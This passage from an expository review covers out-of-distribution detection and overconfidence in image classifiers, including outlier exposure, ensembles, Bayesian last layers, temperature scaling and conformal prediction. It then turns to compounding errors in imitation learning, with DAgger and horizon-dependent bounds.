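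The evidence from language is weaker. BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, accepted at least 95% of the pairs in a collection written from image captions. But those pairs have the same three labels as the training data, so this is covariate shift, and the model may have classified many of them correctly.

Adding a distance score to a confidence score helped on textures but did not clearly help on the other two image sets. Li and colleagues extend their criticism to ensembles and outlier exposure, which trains a network to give low-confidence outputs on a chosen set of unfamiliar images.

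### Finding likely errors instead

One reply is that users mostly need to know which answers are wrong, and label uncertainty is a sensible guide to that. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a radiology tool that must, for each image, either act on its output or pass the case to a person.

Softmax confidence is hard to beat at this task. Kalita and Singh compared it with a consistency score, which measures whether a prediction stays the same under six mild changes to the image, such as a small rotation or slight blur. On clean images, the consistency score was worse at finding errors in every family of networks. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

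Consistency was more useful when confidence was distorted. It separated adversarial images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. A value below 0.5 means that the adversarial images tended to receive higher confidence than the clean ones.

The reply is convincing for covariate shift, where the classifier may still be right. Under semantic shift, though, a user who cares only about errors still needs a warning when a cat-and-dog classifier is shown an aeroplane, and the classifier's confidence will not always be low enough to provide one.

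### What familiar examples alone can teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, in general, no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of out-of-distribution input from familiar examples alone. Their paper extends *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), which won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

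They consider a collection of possible situations, each of which pairs a familiar distribution with an out-of-distribution one. Detection is learnable if there is an algorithm A that satisfies, in every situation D,

E[R_D(A(S))] − inf_h R_D(h) ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows

Here S is a training set of n familiar examples. R_D(h) is the average loss of classifier h on a mixture of familiar and out-of-distribution inputs, where the correct output for an out-of-distribution input is an extra label, "unknown". The second term is the lowest loss any permitted classifier can reach. With enough familiar examples, the algorithm must do nearly as well as if it had been given the out-of-distribution inputs in advance.

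No algorithm can do this if the two distributions may overlap freely. Suppose a dog classifier will also receive images of wolves, some of which look exactly like dogs. The best decision for such an image depends on how common wolves will be among the inputs, and photographs of dogs contain no information about that.

Fang and colleagues proved that, even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs do not overlap, fully connected networks can learn to tell them apart if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible 32 × 32 colour images. Because the guarantee holds only as the number of training examples grows, it may require far more examples than anyone could collect.

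The positive results restrict the situations further. For example, detection is learnable when out-of-distribution images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, though some remain negative even without overlap. All these theorems concern the worst case in a collection of situations, so a detector they rule out as a general solution may still work well on the inputs a particular system receives.

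### Benchmark results for near and far shifts

*OpenOOD* (2022) introduced a widely used benchmark that separates near shifts from far ones. In its near datasets only the classes are new, while in its far datasets the images also have an obviously different style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is a near dataset and photos of house numbers are a far one.

Results from Li and colleagues (2025) show how much the distinction matters. The table gives miss rates for four ImageNet networks on a near set, ImageNet-OOD, and a far set of textures. The largest logit is closely related to the energy score.

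| Network | Near, softmax confidence | Near, largest logit | Far, softmax confidence | Far, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| ViT-S/16 | 80% | 80% | 67% | 58% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% | 71% | 55% | 47% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56% | 45% | 48% | 34% |

Near shifts were harder to detect for every network and with both scores. Using the largest logit helped consistently on textures, but only helped DINOv2 on the near set. If the detector in the base-rate example had the same miss rate as ResNet-50 with softmax confidence on the near set, it would catch about 23 of the 100 out-of-distribution inputs, and about one alarm in 220 would be real.

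Larger networks and more varied training data improve detection, but on out-of-distribution test sets that resemble the training data, some of the gain may come from having already seen the test classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, did especially well on ImageNet-OOD, whose photographs come from ImageNet-21K.

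No detection score performs best in every case. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a dozen scores on the OpenOOD tests. The table gives the AUROC for some of them, averaged over the near and far sets.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.898 | 0.786 | 0.816 |
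| Energy | 0.900 | 0.802 | 0.840 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.879 | 0.658 | 0.667 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.922 | 0.817 | 0.826 |
| ASH | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.887 |
| FOLD-R | 0.923 | 0.822 | 0.880 |

ASH removes weak features and rescales the rest before computing the energy. It had the highest AUROC on ImageNet and the lowest on CIFAR-10. Park and colleagues' FOLD-R caps unusually large features, then measures how sharply the energy curves as the features change. It was the most consistent of the six methods, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.001 higher than that of nearest neighbours.

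*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports benchmark results separately for near, mid and far shifts. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes performed best on near shifts, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the shift grew. In finetuned vision transformers, the best-performing scores were mostly those that measure how much of an input's features cannot be reconstructed from the main directions of the training features.

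They also tried to use the way a network's training features cluster to predict which detection scores would suit it, without any out-of-distribution examples. They fitted the predictor on one architecture and applied it to another. The gap between the best score on the predicted shortlist and the best one available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed score. A user would still have to choose from the shortlist.

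The labels "near" and "far" are not consistent. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier class house numbers as mid for CIFAR networks and far for networks trained on a small version of ImageNet. Park and colleagues note that OpenOOD sorted its test sets for ImageNet into near and far by how hard they were to detect. A finding that near sets are harder to detect there is therefore partly true by construction. This objection doesn't apply to ImageNet-OOD, which counts as near because of its content alone.

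Most of these tests also draw the familiar images from the same source as the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) added a "full-spectrum" test in which the detector must accept familiar classes under covariate shift and still reject new classes. This was a significant challenge for every method in the study.

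## Training networks to be less certain or to abstain

Detectors try to withhold a network's output when the input looks unfamiliar, but they don't change the output. Researchers have also tried to train networks to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs or to decline to answer. These methods work well on noise and on images very unlike the training data. They are much less effective on new classes that resemble the known ones, and some make the network less accurate on familiar images.

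### Training on noise

The ordinary training loss does not constrain outputs on unfamiliar inputs, so the most direct remedy is to add a term that does. Hein and colleagues, who proved that a ReLU network's confidence can rise towards certainty far from the data, trained image classifiers with the loss

(1/N) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ · E[ maxₖ log pₖ(Z) ]

The first term is the usual cross-entropy over N training examples. In the second, Z is a noise image, and the maximum selects the most probable class. With ten classes, this term is 0 when the network is certain and falls to its minimum, log 0.1 or about −2.3, when every class gets probability 0.1. λ is the weight of the second term. They used λ = 1, with noise making up half of each training batch. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result.

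A network can be unsure about such noise and still be certain about a slightly altered version of it. The worst-case version of the loss therefore replaces each noise image with the nearby image that gets the highest confidence:

E[ max { maxₖ log pₖ(u) : ‖u − Z‖∞ ≤ 0.3 } ]

The limit lets each pixel change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so the training procedure takes 40 small steps that each raise the confidence and then trains on the resulting image. The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks.

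| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise | Worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Adversarially altered CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

Adversarial noise is noise that a search has altered to raise the network's confidence. Training on plain noise hardly helped against it, while training on worst-case noise remained effective even against a 200-step search. Neither method made the network less accurate. On noise scaled up and clipped to the valid pixel range, the network was more than 95% confident on 99.9% of images after ordinary training, but on only 3.4% after worst-case training.

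Confidence on CIFAR-100 did not change. CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks, and CIFAR-10 has a truck class. Blurred noise contains nothing like a pickup, so a network can minimise the second term by responding to the blur and the lack of objects. The first term rewards high confidence whenever wheels and a cab appear. To lower its confidence on pickups, the network would need a feature that separates them from other trucks, and neither term rewards learning one. Images of house numbers are fairly smooth and have little detail, which may be why training on blurred noise carried over to them.

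### Real images as outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real images in place of noise. Their second term is the cross-entropy between an even split and the network's output on an outlier x′:

−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)

It is smallest when all K classes get the same probability. For the CIFAR networks, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web. Hendrycks and colleagues finetuned a trained network for ten passes through the data, which raised its error rate on CIFAR-10 only from 5.16% to 5.27%. Across eight kinds of unfamiliar image, the average AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 0.893 to 0.978.

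Outliers helped even when they did not resemble the test images. For example, a house-number classifier finetuned on the web pictures became better at flagging emojis. Variety mattered more than resemblance, since a CIFAR-10 network improved as the number of outlier classes grew from 10 to 30, but hardly at all beyond that. Artificial outliers were less useful than real images. When the outliers were training images with added noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Images from a generative network raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.896, while real images raised it to 0.972.

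Classes similar to the training classes remained hard to detect. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised the AUROC from 0.879 to 0.933, which is much better than noise training achieved. But some of this gain may come from having seen the test classes during training. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images themselves from the web collection, but other pictures of the same kinds of object probably remained. For a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose only from 0.754 to 0.757. For a network trained on 365 kinds of scene and tested on 69 others, it rose from 0.615 to 0.631.

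If near classes are the problem, one could generate outliers that lie between the training classes. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) compress every training image into a short vector. They divide the vector space into cells, one for each image, and look for neighbouring cells whose vectors point in very different directions. They blend the two vectors and decode the result into a picture with features of both images, then push the network during training to split its probability evenly on that picture.

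Training with the blended images lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on CIFAR-100 from 86.0% to 64.8%, while outlier exposure lowered it only to 80.9%. The blended images also raised test error by nearly a third, from 5.8% to 7.5%. For a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, confidence rose from 56.3% to 61.9% with the blended images and to 65.0% with outlier exposure. This may be because CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, many of them similar, which leaves little room between the known classes and the new ones.

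On ImageNet, training on noise changed the average confidence on five sets of unfamiliar photographs by about one percentage point or less. Training on the blended images lowered it on all five, by 2.5 to 8.9 points, but also raised average confidence on familiar photographs to 88.9% while accuracy fell to 73.6%. Tang and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 2.7% for this network. That seems inconsistent with these figures, because the error cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is about 15 points. They may have calculated it after some further correction.

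### Why averaging several networks can help

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed a remedy that does not require training on outliers. Several networks are trained separately on the same task, and their probabilities are averaged. The training loss does not determine the networks' predictions on unfamiliar inputs, so those predictions can differ, and averaging conflicting predictions lowers the confidence.

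The disagreement is also informative in itself. With H for entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread, one can calculate

disagreement = H(average of the members' probabilities) − average of H(each member's probabilities)

Disagreement between networks can be measured as the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their individual entropies. Suppose two networks each give a blurred photograph 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog. Both terms are 0.693, so the disagreement is zero. If one network instead gives cat 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the average prediction is still 0.5, but each network's own entropy is only 0.056, so the disagreement is 0.637. A single softmax output cannot distinguish uncertainty due to an ambiguous input from uncertainty due to a lack of training data.

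However, the members of an ensemble may not disagree when they are wrong, because they usually share an architecture and a training set, and therefore many of the same shortcuts. For example, they might all classify stars and moons by position and agree that a moon is a star because it is in a corner where stars appeared in training.

### A Bayesian last layer

A Bayesian network averages over a distribution of weights instead of a handful of networks, which takes a lot of computation if the distribution covers every layer. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* limits the distribution to the last layer. It uses the trained weights μ as the mean and derives a covariance matrix Σ from the curvature of the loss. If changing a weight hardly affects the loss, the data barely constrain that weight, so its variance is large.

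For two classes and last-layer features φ, the averaged prediction is approximately 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where

z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) · φᵀΣφ)

An ordinary network uses only the numerator, which grows in proportion to φ. Here the denominator eventually grows in proportion to φ as well, so z levels off. The paper proves that, far from the data, the confidence is at most

1 / (1 + exp(−‖μ‖ / √((π/8) · λ_min)))

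where λ_min is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. If μ has length 2 and λ_min is 16, the limit is 0.69. With λ_min at 1 it is 0.96, and with λ_min at 0.01 it differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁴. The theorem therefore rules out certainty in the limit without ensuring that the confidence is usefully low.

The width of the distribution depends on a setting called the prior variance. Raising it lowers confidence on inputs far from the training data, but also on familiar ones. The researchers chose the value to give high confidence on held-out familiar images and low confidence on random noise, so this method also uses out-of-distribution inputs, but only to set one number. The method doesn't move the boundary between two classes, and it can be added to an already trained network. Predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and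 151 for one of the methods that cover all layers.

The proof covers only two classes, and the experiments with ten classes gave mixed results. On noise scaled up by a factor of 2,000, the Bayesian last layer lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but lowered a digit classifier's only from 100% to 99.9%. Measured by AUROC, the gain on ordinary unfamiliar images was small, from 0.958 to 0.964 for house numbers shown to the CIFAR-10 network.

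*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* explains why confidence can stay high far from the training data. With finitely many features, the variance of the output grows with the square of the distance r from the data. The standard deviation therefore grows like r, as does the logit, so the ratio of logit to standard deviation approaches a constant. The paper adds infinitely many ReLU features, modeled with a Gaussian process, which make the variance grow like r³. The ratio then falls like 1/√r, and the confidence approaches an even split. The addition leaves predictions near the data unaffected, so it is not meant to help with nearby unfamiliar inputs such as a pickup truck.

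Bayesian neural networks have tended to be worse than non-Bayesian methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, suspected that this was because the best non-Bayesian methods trained on outliers and the Bayesian ones did not. They tried four ways of adding outliers to Bayesian training, and the resulting networks were competitive. Training on outliers therefore seems to explain much of the earlier difference.

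Bayesian methods may help more when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained digit classifiers on 500 examples and tested whether the entropy of the output could separate clothing from digits. The AUROC was 0.83 for a Bayesian network and 0.52 for an ordinary one. The Bayesian network also classified digits more accurately (92.6% against 84.2%), which may explain part of the difference in AUROC. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and weights pretrained on ImageNet, the Bayesian network was barely better at detecting CIFAR-100 images, with an AUROC of 0.834 against 0.827.

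### Distance-aware layers and a "none of these" class

Replacing a deep network's last layer with a Gaussian process applied to its features can give it some of a radial basis function network's uncertainty far from the training data. The paper on Bayesian last layers also tested this design, which lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on the scaled noise to 56.5% and separated house numbers from photographs like those in the training data with an AUROC of 0.986.

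With a CIFAR-100 network, the same design did worse than an ordinary network, with an AUROC for house numbers of 0.631 compared with 0.788. Like a distance-based detector, the layer cannot help when familiar and unfamiliar images have similar features. The Gaussian process also requires retraining, and the simpler Bayesian last layer generally did better.

Adding a class for "none of these" seems more straightforward, since the network could then label an aeroplane correctly. But an extra class with an ordinary logit is just one more competitor. The theorem on ReLU networks says that some class will win far from the data, and that class may still be "dog". Rashid and colleagues therefore gave the extra class a logit that grows faster than the others:

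z_none = Σⱼ wⱼ · hⱼ(x)² + b, with every wⱼ > 0

Here hⱼ(x) is the j-th feature in the last layer. The extra class's logit depends on the squares of the features, while the other logits depend on the features themselves, so it must eventually overtake them if the features keep growing. Rashid and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, the extra class has the largest logit far enough out in almost every direction. For other networks, they proved the weaker result that no original class's probability approaches 1.

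Suppose there is one feature of size h, the dog logit is 3h, and the extra logit is 0.1h² + 2. The extra class wins when h is above about 29, and also when h is below about 0.7, because the constant 2 then outweighs the weak evidence for "dog". The low range could matter more for photographs, since Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images often have weaker features than familiar ones. A wolf would probably fall between the two ranges, where "dog" wins.

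The squared features alone are not enough for the wolf, so Rashid and colleagues also train the extra class on a set of outliers, which again raises the question of which outliers to choose. An extra class may not be the best way to use ordinary unfamiliar images in training. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with a reject class detected outliers less well than classifiers trained to spread their probability evenly over the known classes.

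### Fitting the temperature with unrelated images

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tried to improve temperature scaling under shift by adding a few unrelated images to the familiar ones used for fitting. The added images were close-ups of textures, about a tenth as many as the familiar images. They trained 420 models for eight tasks, including classifying wildlife photographs, chest X-rays, mammograms and tissue slides, and studied realistic shifts such as new hospitals, scanners and places.

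For single models, this improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even though the textures were unrelated to images such as mammograms. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted images. After accounting for the use of outliers, Roschewitz and colleagues found no significant difference between the correction methods. The textures probably help by raising the fitted temperature. Li and Hoiem had already found that a higher temperature would have suited unfamiliar images better. The higher temperature also explains the main drawback, which is that calibration on familiar images often got worse, because one temperature cannot suit both kinds of image.

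Adjusting the temperature for each image, based on how far it is from the training examples in the network's feature space, should avoid this compromise. In practice, this method helped substantially on mammograms, worsened some results on tissue slides, and made little difference on many of the other tasks.

Outliers had the opposite effect on ensembles. Averaging three models improved calibration with every correction method, but fitting the temperature with textures often made an ensemble's calibration worse on both shifted and familiar images. Averaging already lowers confidence, so a higher temperature may lower it too far. Fitting each model's temperature on familiar images before averaging worked best under shift, while fitting one temperature after averaging tended to work better on familiar images.

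Some training losses also discourage extreme confidence. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class slightly below 1, for example to 0.955 with ten classes, and raises the target for each of the others to 0.005. Entropy regularisation rewards the network for spreading its probabilities across classes. Without any later correction, models trained with both had the lowest calibration error under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them their error was half that of ordinarily trained models. After correction, no training loss was consistently better than another.

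Finetuned foundation models, which start from very large general-purpose networks, were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. A further test indicated that the pretraining, not their size, was the reason. With pretraining, calibration still gets worse as the shift grows, as Hekler and colleagues found with corrupted skin images.

### Making abstention the default

A system with calibrated confidence still needs a rule for when to abstain. Kang and colleagues built that rule into the loss by training a network to predict the reward for each possible action on a CIFAR-10 photograph: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. The system then takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

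If the features of an unfamiliar image fade, the predictions drift towards the optimal constant solution, which for squared error is the average reward of each action. Any given class is right for one photograph in ten, so its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining always earns 0, so a network that can't extract useful information from an input abstains. On such inputs, an ordinary classifier's probabilities approach 0.1 for each class, but it cannot abstain, so it still outputs one of the classes.

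On CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets, the reward predictor abstained more often as the shift grew, and its lead in reward over the ordinary classifier widened. Its reward came fairly close to that of an "oracle", a classifier whose temperature Kang and colleagues had fitted on the shifted images. They note that better methods for abstaining probably exist. The ordinary classifier was also a weak baseline, because it never abstained. With these rewards, answering has a positive expected reward only if the confidence p satisfies p − 4(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.8. A classifier that abstained below 0.8 would benefit from the same drift, since 0.1 is far below the threshold.

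Whether the drift leads to abstention depends on the rewards and the mix of classes. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −c and abstaining scores 0, then with K equally common classes the constant prediction favours abstaining only if c is greater than 1/(K − 1), which is about 0.11 for ten classes. When one class is much more common than the others, answering can score better than abstaining even with a heavy penalty. For example, if 99% of training scans are healthy and the penalty is 4, always answering "healthy" scores an average of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.95. The method also doesn't help with inputs whose features stay strong, such as the moon in the wrong corner.

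### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any trained classifier. The user takes n held-out examples and computes a score for each, such as 1 minus the probability the classifier gives the correct class. The user then sorts the scores in increasing order. For sets that should contain the right answer 90% of the time, the threshold is the score at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. The set for a new input contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

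With 99 held-out photographs of cats, dogs and rabbits, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. Probabilities of 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.04 for rabbit give the set {cat}, while 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 give {cat, dog}. When the set contains several classes, the user can ask a person.

The guarantee requires the new example and the held-out ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor network produces larger sets. The 90% is an average over all inputs, so the sets could contain the correct label 99% of the time for cats and much less often for rabbits.

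Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If the network gives the correct class a probability below 0.3 on a quarter of the photographs of unseen breeds, the sets will contain the correct class for only 75% of them, and the output will not show this. Under covariate shift, one can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to held-out examples of the kinds that have become more common. This requires knowing how the mix of inputs has changed, and it cannot help with breeds missing from the held-out examples. No set drawn from cat, dog and rabbit contains the right answer for a photograph of an aeroplane. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for that photograph, the method returns {cat}, as it would for an easy photograph of a cat.

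## How small mistakes carry an imitating policy away from its training data

Remedies for overconfident classifiers take each input as given, but when a policy is trained by behaviour cloning, its own mistakes can lead it away from its training data. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that these errors can compound, with the loss in performance growing as the square of the horizon. Later work found that the loss hardly depends on the horizon under some conditions and grows exponentially with it under others.

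### A bound that grows with the square of the horizon

Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. On the states the expert visits, the learned policy's action differs from the expert's at an average rate of e per step. To bound the policy's extra cost, we can compare a run of the policy with a run of the expert that has the same starting state and the same random events. Until the policy's first mistake, both runs pass through the same states at the same cost.

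Let eₛ be the policy's error rate at step s on the expert's states. The chance that its first mistake comes at step s is at most eₛ, because the policy is still in the expert's state at that moment. The chance of a mistake by step t is therefore at most e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ, which is no more than Te. After a mistake, the training error says nothing about what happens, so the argument allows an extra cost of 1 at every remaining step. Adding up the T steps gives

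J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²e

where J is the expected total cost. A longer task gives the policy more chances to make its first mistake and more steps in which to suffer from it, hence the two factors of T.

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound allows an extra cost of 10. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step and, after its first mistake, gets every later step wrong, like a car stuck in a ditch. Its expected number of mistakes is

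Σₜ (1 − 0.999ᵗ) ≈ 4.9, summing over t from 1 to 100

Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step while it is in states the expert would visit, and after its first mistake it gets every later step wrong. About 90% of its 100-step runs contain no mistake, and the others go wrong for about half their length on average, so it averages about 4.9 mistakes per run. A policy with the same error rate that recovers at once averages 0.1. Over 200 steps, the first policy averages 18.8 mistakes, nearly four times as many as over 100 steps, and the second averages 0.2. Testing on held-out recordings of the expert wouldn't distinguish the two policies, since both are wrong on 0.1% of the expert's states.

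Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, because there are problems in which the extra cost really does grow with T².

### Asking the expert about the policy's own states

Dean Pomerleau encountered this problem with ALVINN, a network he built in the late 1980s to steer a van. Good drivers rarely drift to the edge of the lane, so their driving provides few images from there. Pomerleau had to create artificial examples by transforming camera images to look as if the van had drifted and pairing them with steering that would bring it back.

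Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects off-course examples from the policy's own runs:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add these states and actions to the dataset and train a new policy on all of it.
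5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In step 2, the expert can also take over at random moments, which helps in early rounds when the policy is poor.

To bound the cost of a policy, Ross and colleagues imagine that it acts for a while and then hands control to the expert for the rest of the task. Moving the handover one step later makes a difference only if the policy makes a mistake at that step. Suppose one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert acts from then on. Delaying the handover by a step then adds at most u times the chance of a mistake, and adding up all T steps gives

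J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTe

Here e is the error rate on the states the learned policy visits, and u measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. On a wide road, the expert can correct a bad turn within a few steps, so u is small however long the drive is. On a cliff road without a barrier, one wrong turn can ruin the rest of the drive, so u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than the quadratic one.

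DAgger's guarantee is that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of its policies has an extra cost of at most uTe plus a constant, where e is the lowest average error that any single permitted policy could reach on all the states collected. DAgger therefore needs a permitted policy that can imitate the expert both on and off course. The proof also assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, but the loss is generally not convex in the weights of a deep network.

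The experiments used simpler policies than deep networks. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a linear controller steered from the colours in a 25 × 19 pixel image. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly alike and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually replaces the expert with a random mixture of learned policies, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

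In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because no demonstration showed a jump from there. DAgger collected examples of Mario in this position, and its best version travelled an average of about 3,030 units through levels about 4,250 units long. Letting the expert take control some of the time during data collection helped slightly, perhaps because otherwise much of the early data showed Mario stuck in the same place.

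The benefit was smaller in a third task, reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The policy used its guess for the previous letter as one of its inputs. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, and the image of the next letter stays the same.

### When a longer task need not make imitation harder

The quadratic bound treats the error rate e as fixed while the task gets longer. But longer demonstrations also contain more of the expert's actions, which can rule out more bad policies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the extra actions can remove the dependence on the horizon when behaviour cloning uses the logarithmic loss, the usual classification loss applied to the expert's actions. Summed over a whole demonstration, this loss is −log of the probability of choosing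 every action as the expert did, so it treats the demonstration as one long example.

Deterministic policies are the simplest case. Suppose there are 1,000 demonstrations and a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. If a candidate departs from the expert at some point in at least 2% of runs, the chance that it agrees with all 1,000 demonstrations is at most 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.7 in a billion. The chance that any such candidate among the million agrees with all the demonstrations is below 0.2%. A policy that fits all the demonstrations therefore almost certainly follows the expert exactly in more than 98% of runs, regardless of how many steps a run has.

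If the total reward for a run is at most R, a policy that departs from the expert in 2% of runs loses at most 0.02R on average. More generally, for n demonstrations and N candidate policies, the expected loss is at most a constant times

R · log(N) / n

If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows linearly with the horizon. DAgger's bound also grows linearly when the expert can recover quickly from mistakes, but DAgger must query the expert during training.

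This result is consistent with the quadratic bound. Suppose the policy makes exactly one mistake in 2% of the expert's runs. The error rate per step is then e = 0.02/T, so T²e is 0.02T, which grows linearly with T. T²e grows quadratically when the error rate per step stays the same as the task gets longer.

The result holds only if the expert is deterministic and among the candidate policies, and the policy uses the same weights at every step. If the policy can use separate weights for each step, it has more to learn in a longer task, and the bound is quadratic again when rewards come at every step. For experts that act randomly, Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic growth can be unavoidable, though a condition similar to recoverability restores linear growth.

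They also proved that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, questioning the expert during training cannot improve on the logarithmic loss in the worst case. DAgger's success in the driving game is compatible with this result. A linear function of a few hundred pixels probably can't reproduce a human's steering exactly, so the expert was not among the candidates, and more laps could not bring the error down to zero.

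Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and on the Atari game BeamRider by varying the length of the tasks. With rewards scaled to the same range, the imitator's shortfall did not depend on task length for the walker and fell slightly as the task got longer in BeamRider. In experiments on text generation, performance also depended little on length, although those results were less clear.

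### Small errors in continuous actions

A policy that outputs a steering angle will almost always be slightly off, even if it could match an expert exactly when choosing between buttons. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example. A learner sees n exact values of an unknown function that doesn't change too steeply between 0 and 1. It can get its typical error down to about 1/n, but in the worst case its predictions almost never equal the right values. If every inexact action counts as a mistake, e is then close to 1, and the bounds above allow the maximum possible cost. Rounding actions to a grid would make exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can grow exponentially.

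Everything then depends on whether small differences between the policy's actions and the expert's stay small. Simchowitz and colleagues study systems that are stable in a strong sense. If two runs pass through states x and x′ under actions u and u′, then

‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖, with ρ < 1

One would expect imitation to be safe if the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it.

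But in some systems of this kind, a smooth, deterministic imitator can do exponentially worse when it acts than it does on the expert's states. Let ε be the training error that a good learner can reach. For any method that returns such policies, there is at least one system in the family where the expected extra cost is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ · ε, up to a cap. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for T = 100 and 17,000 for T = 200. The result also covers smooth policies with added random noise, provided the noise does not depend on the state. It applies to both behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning, as long as the method learns from the expert's recordings alone.

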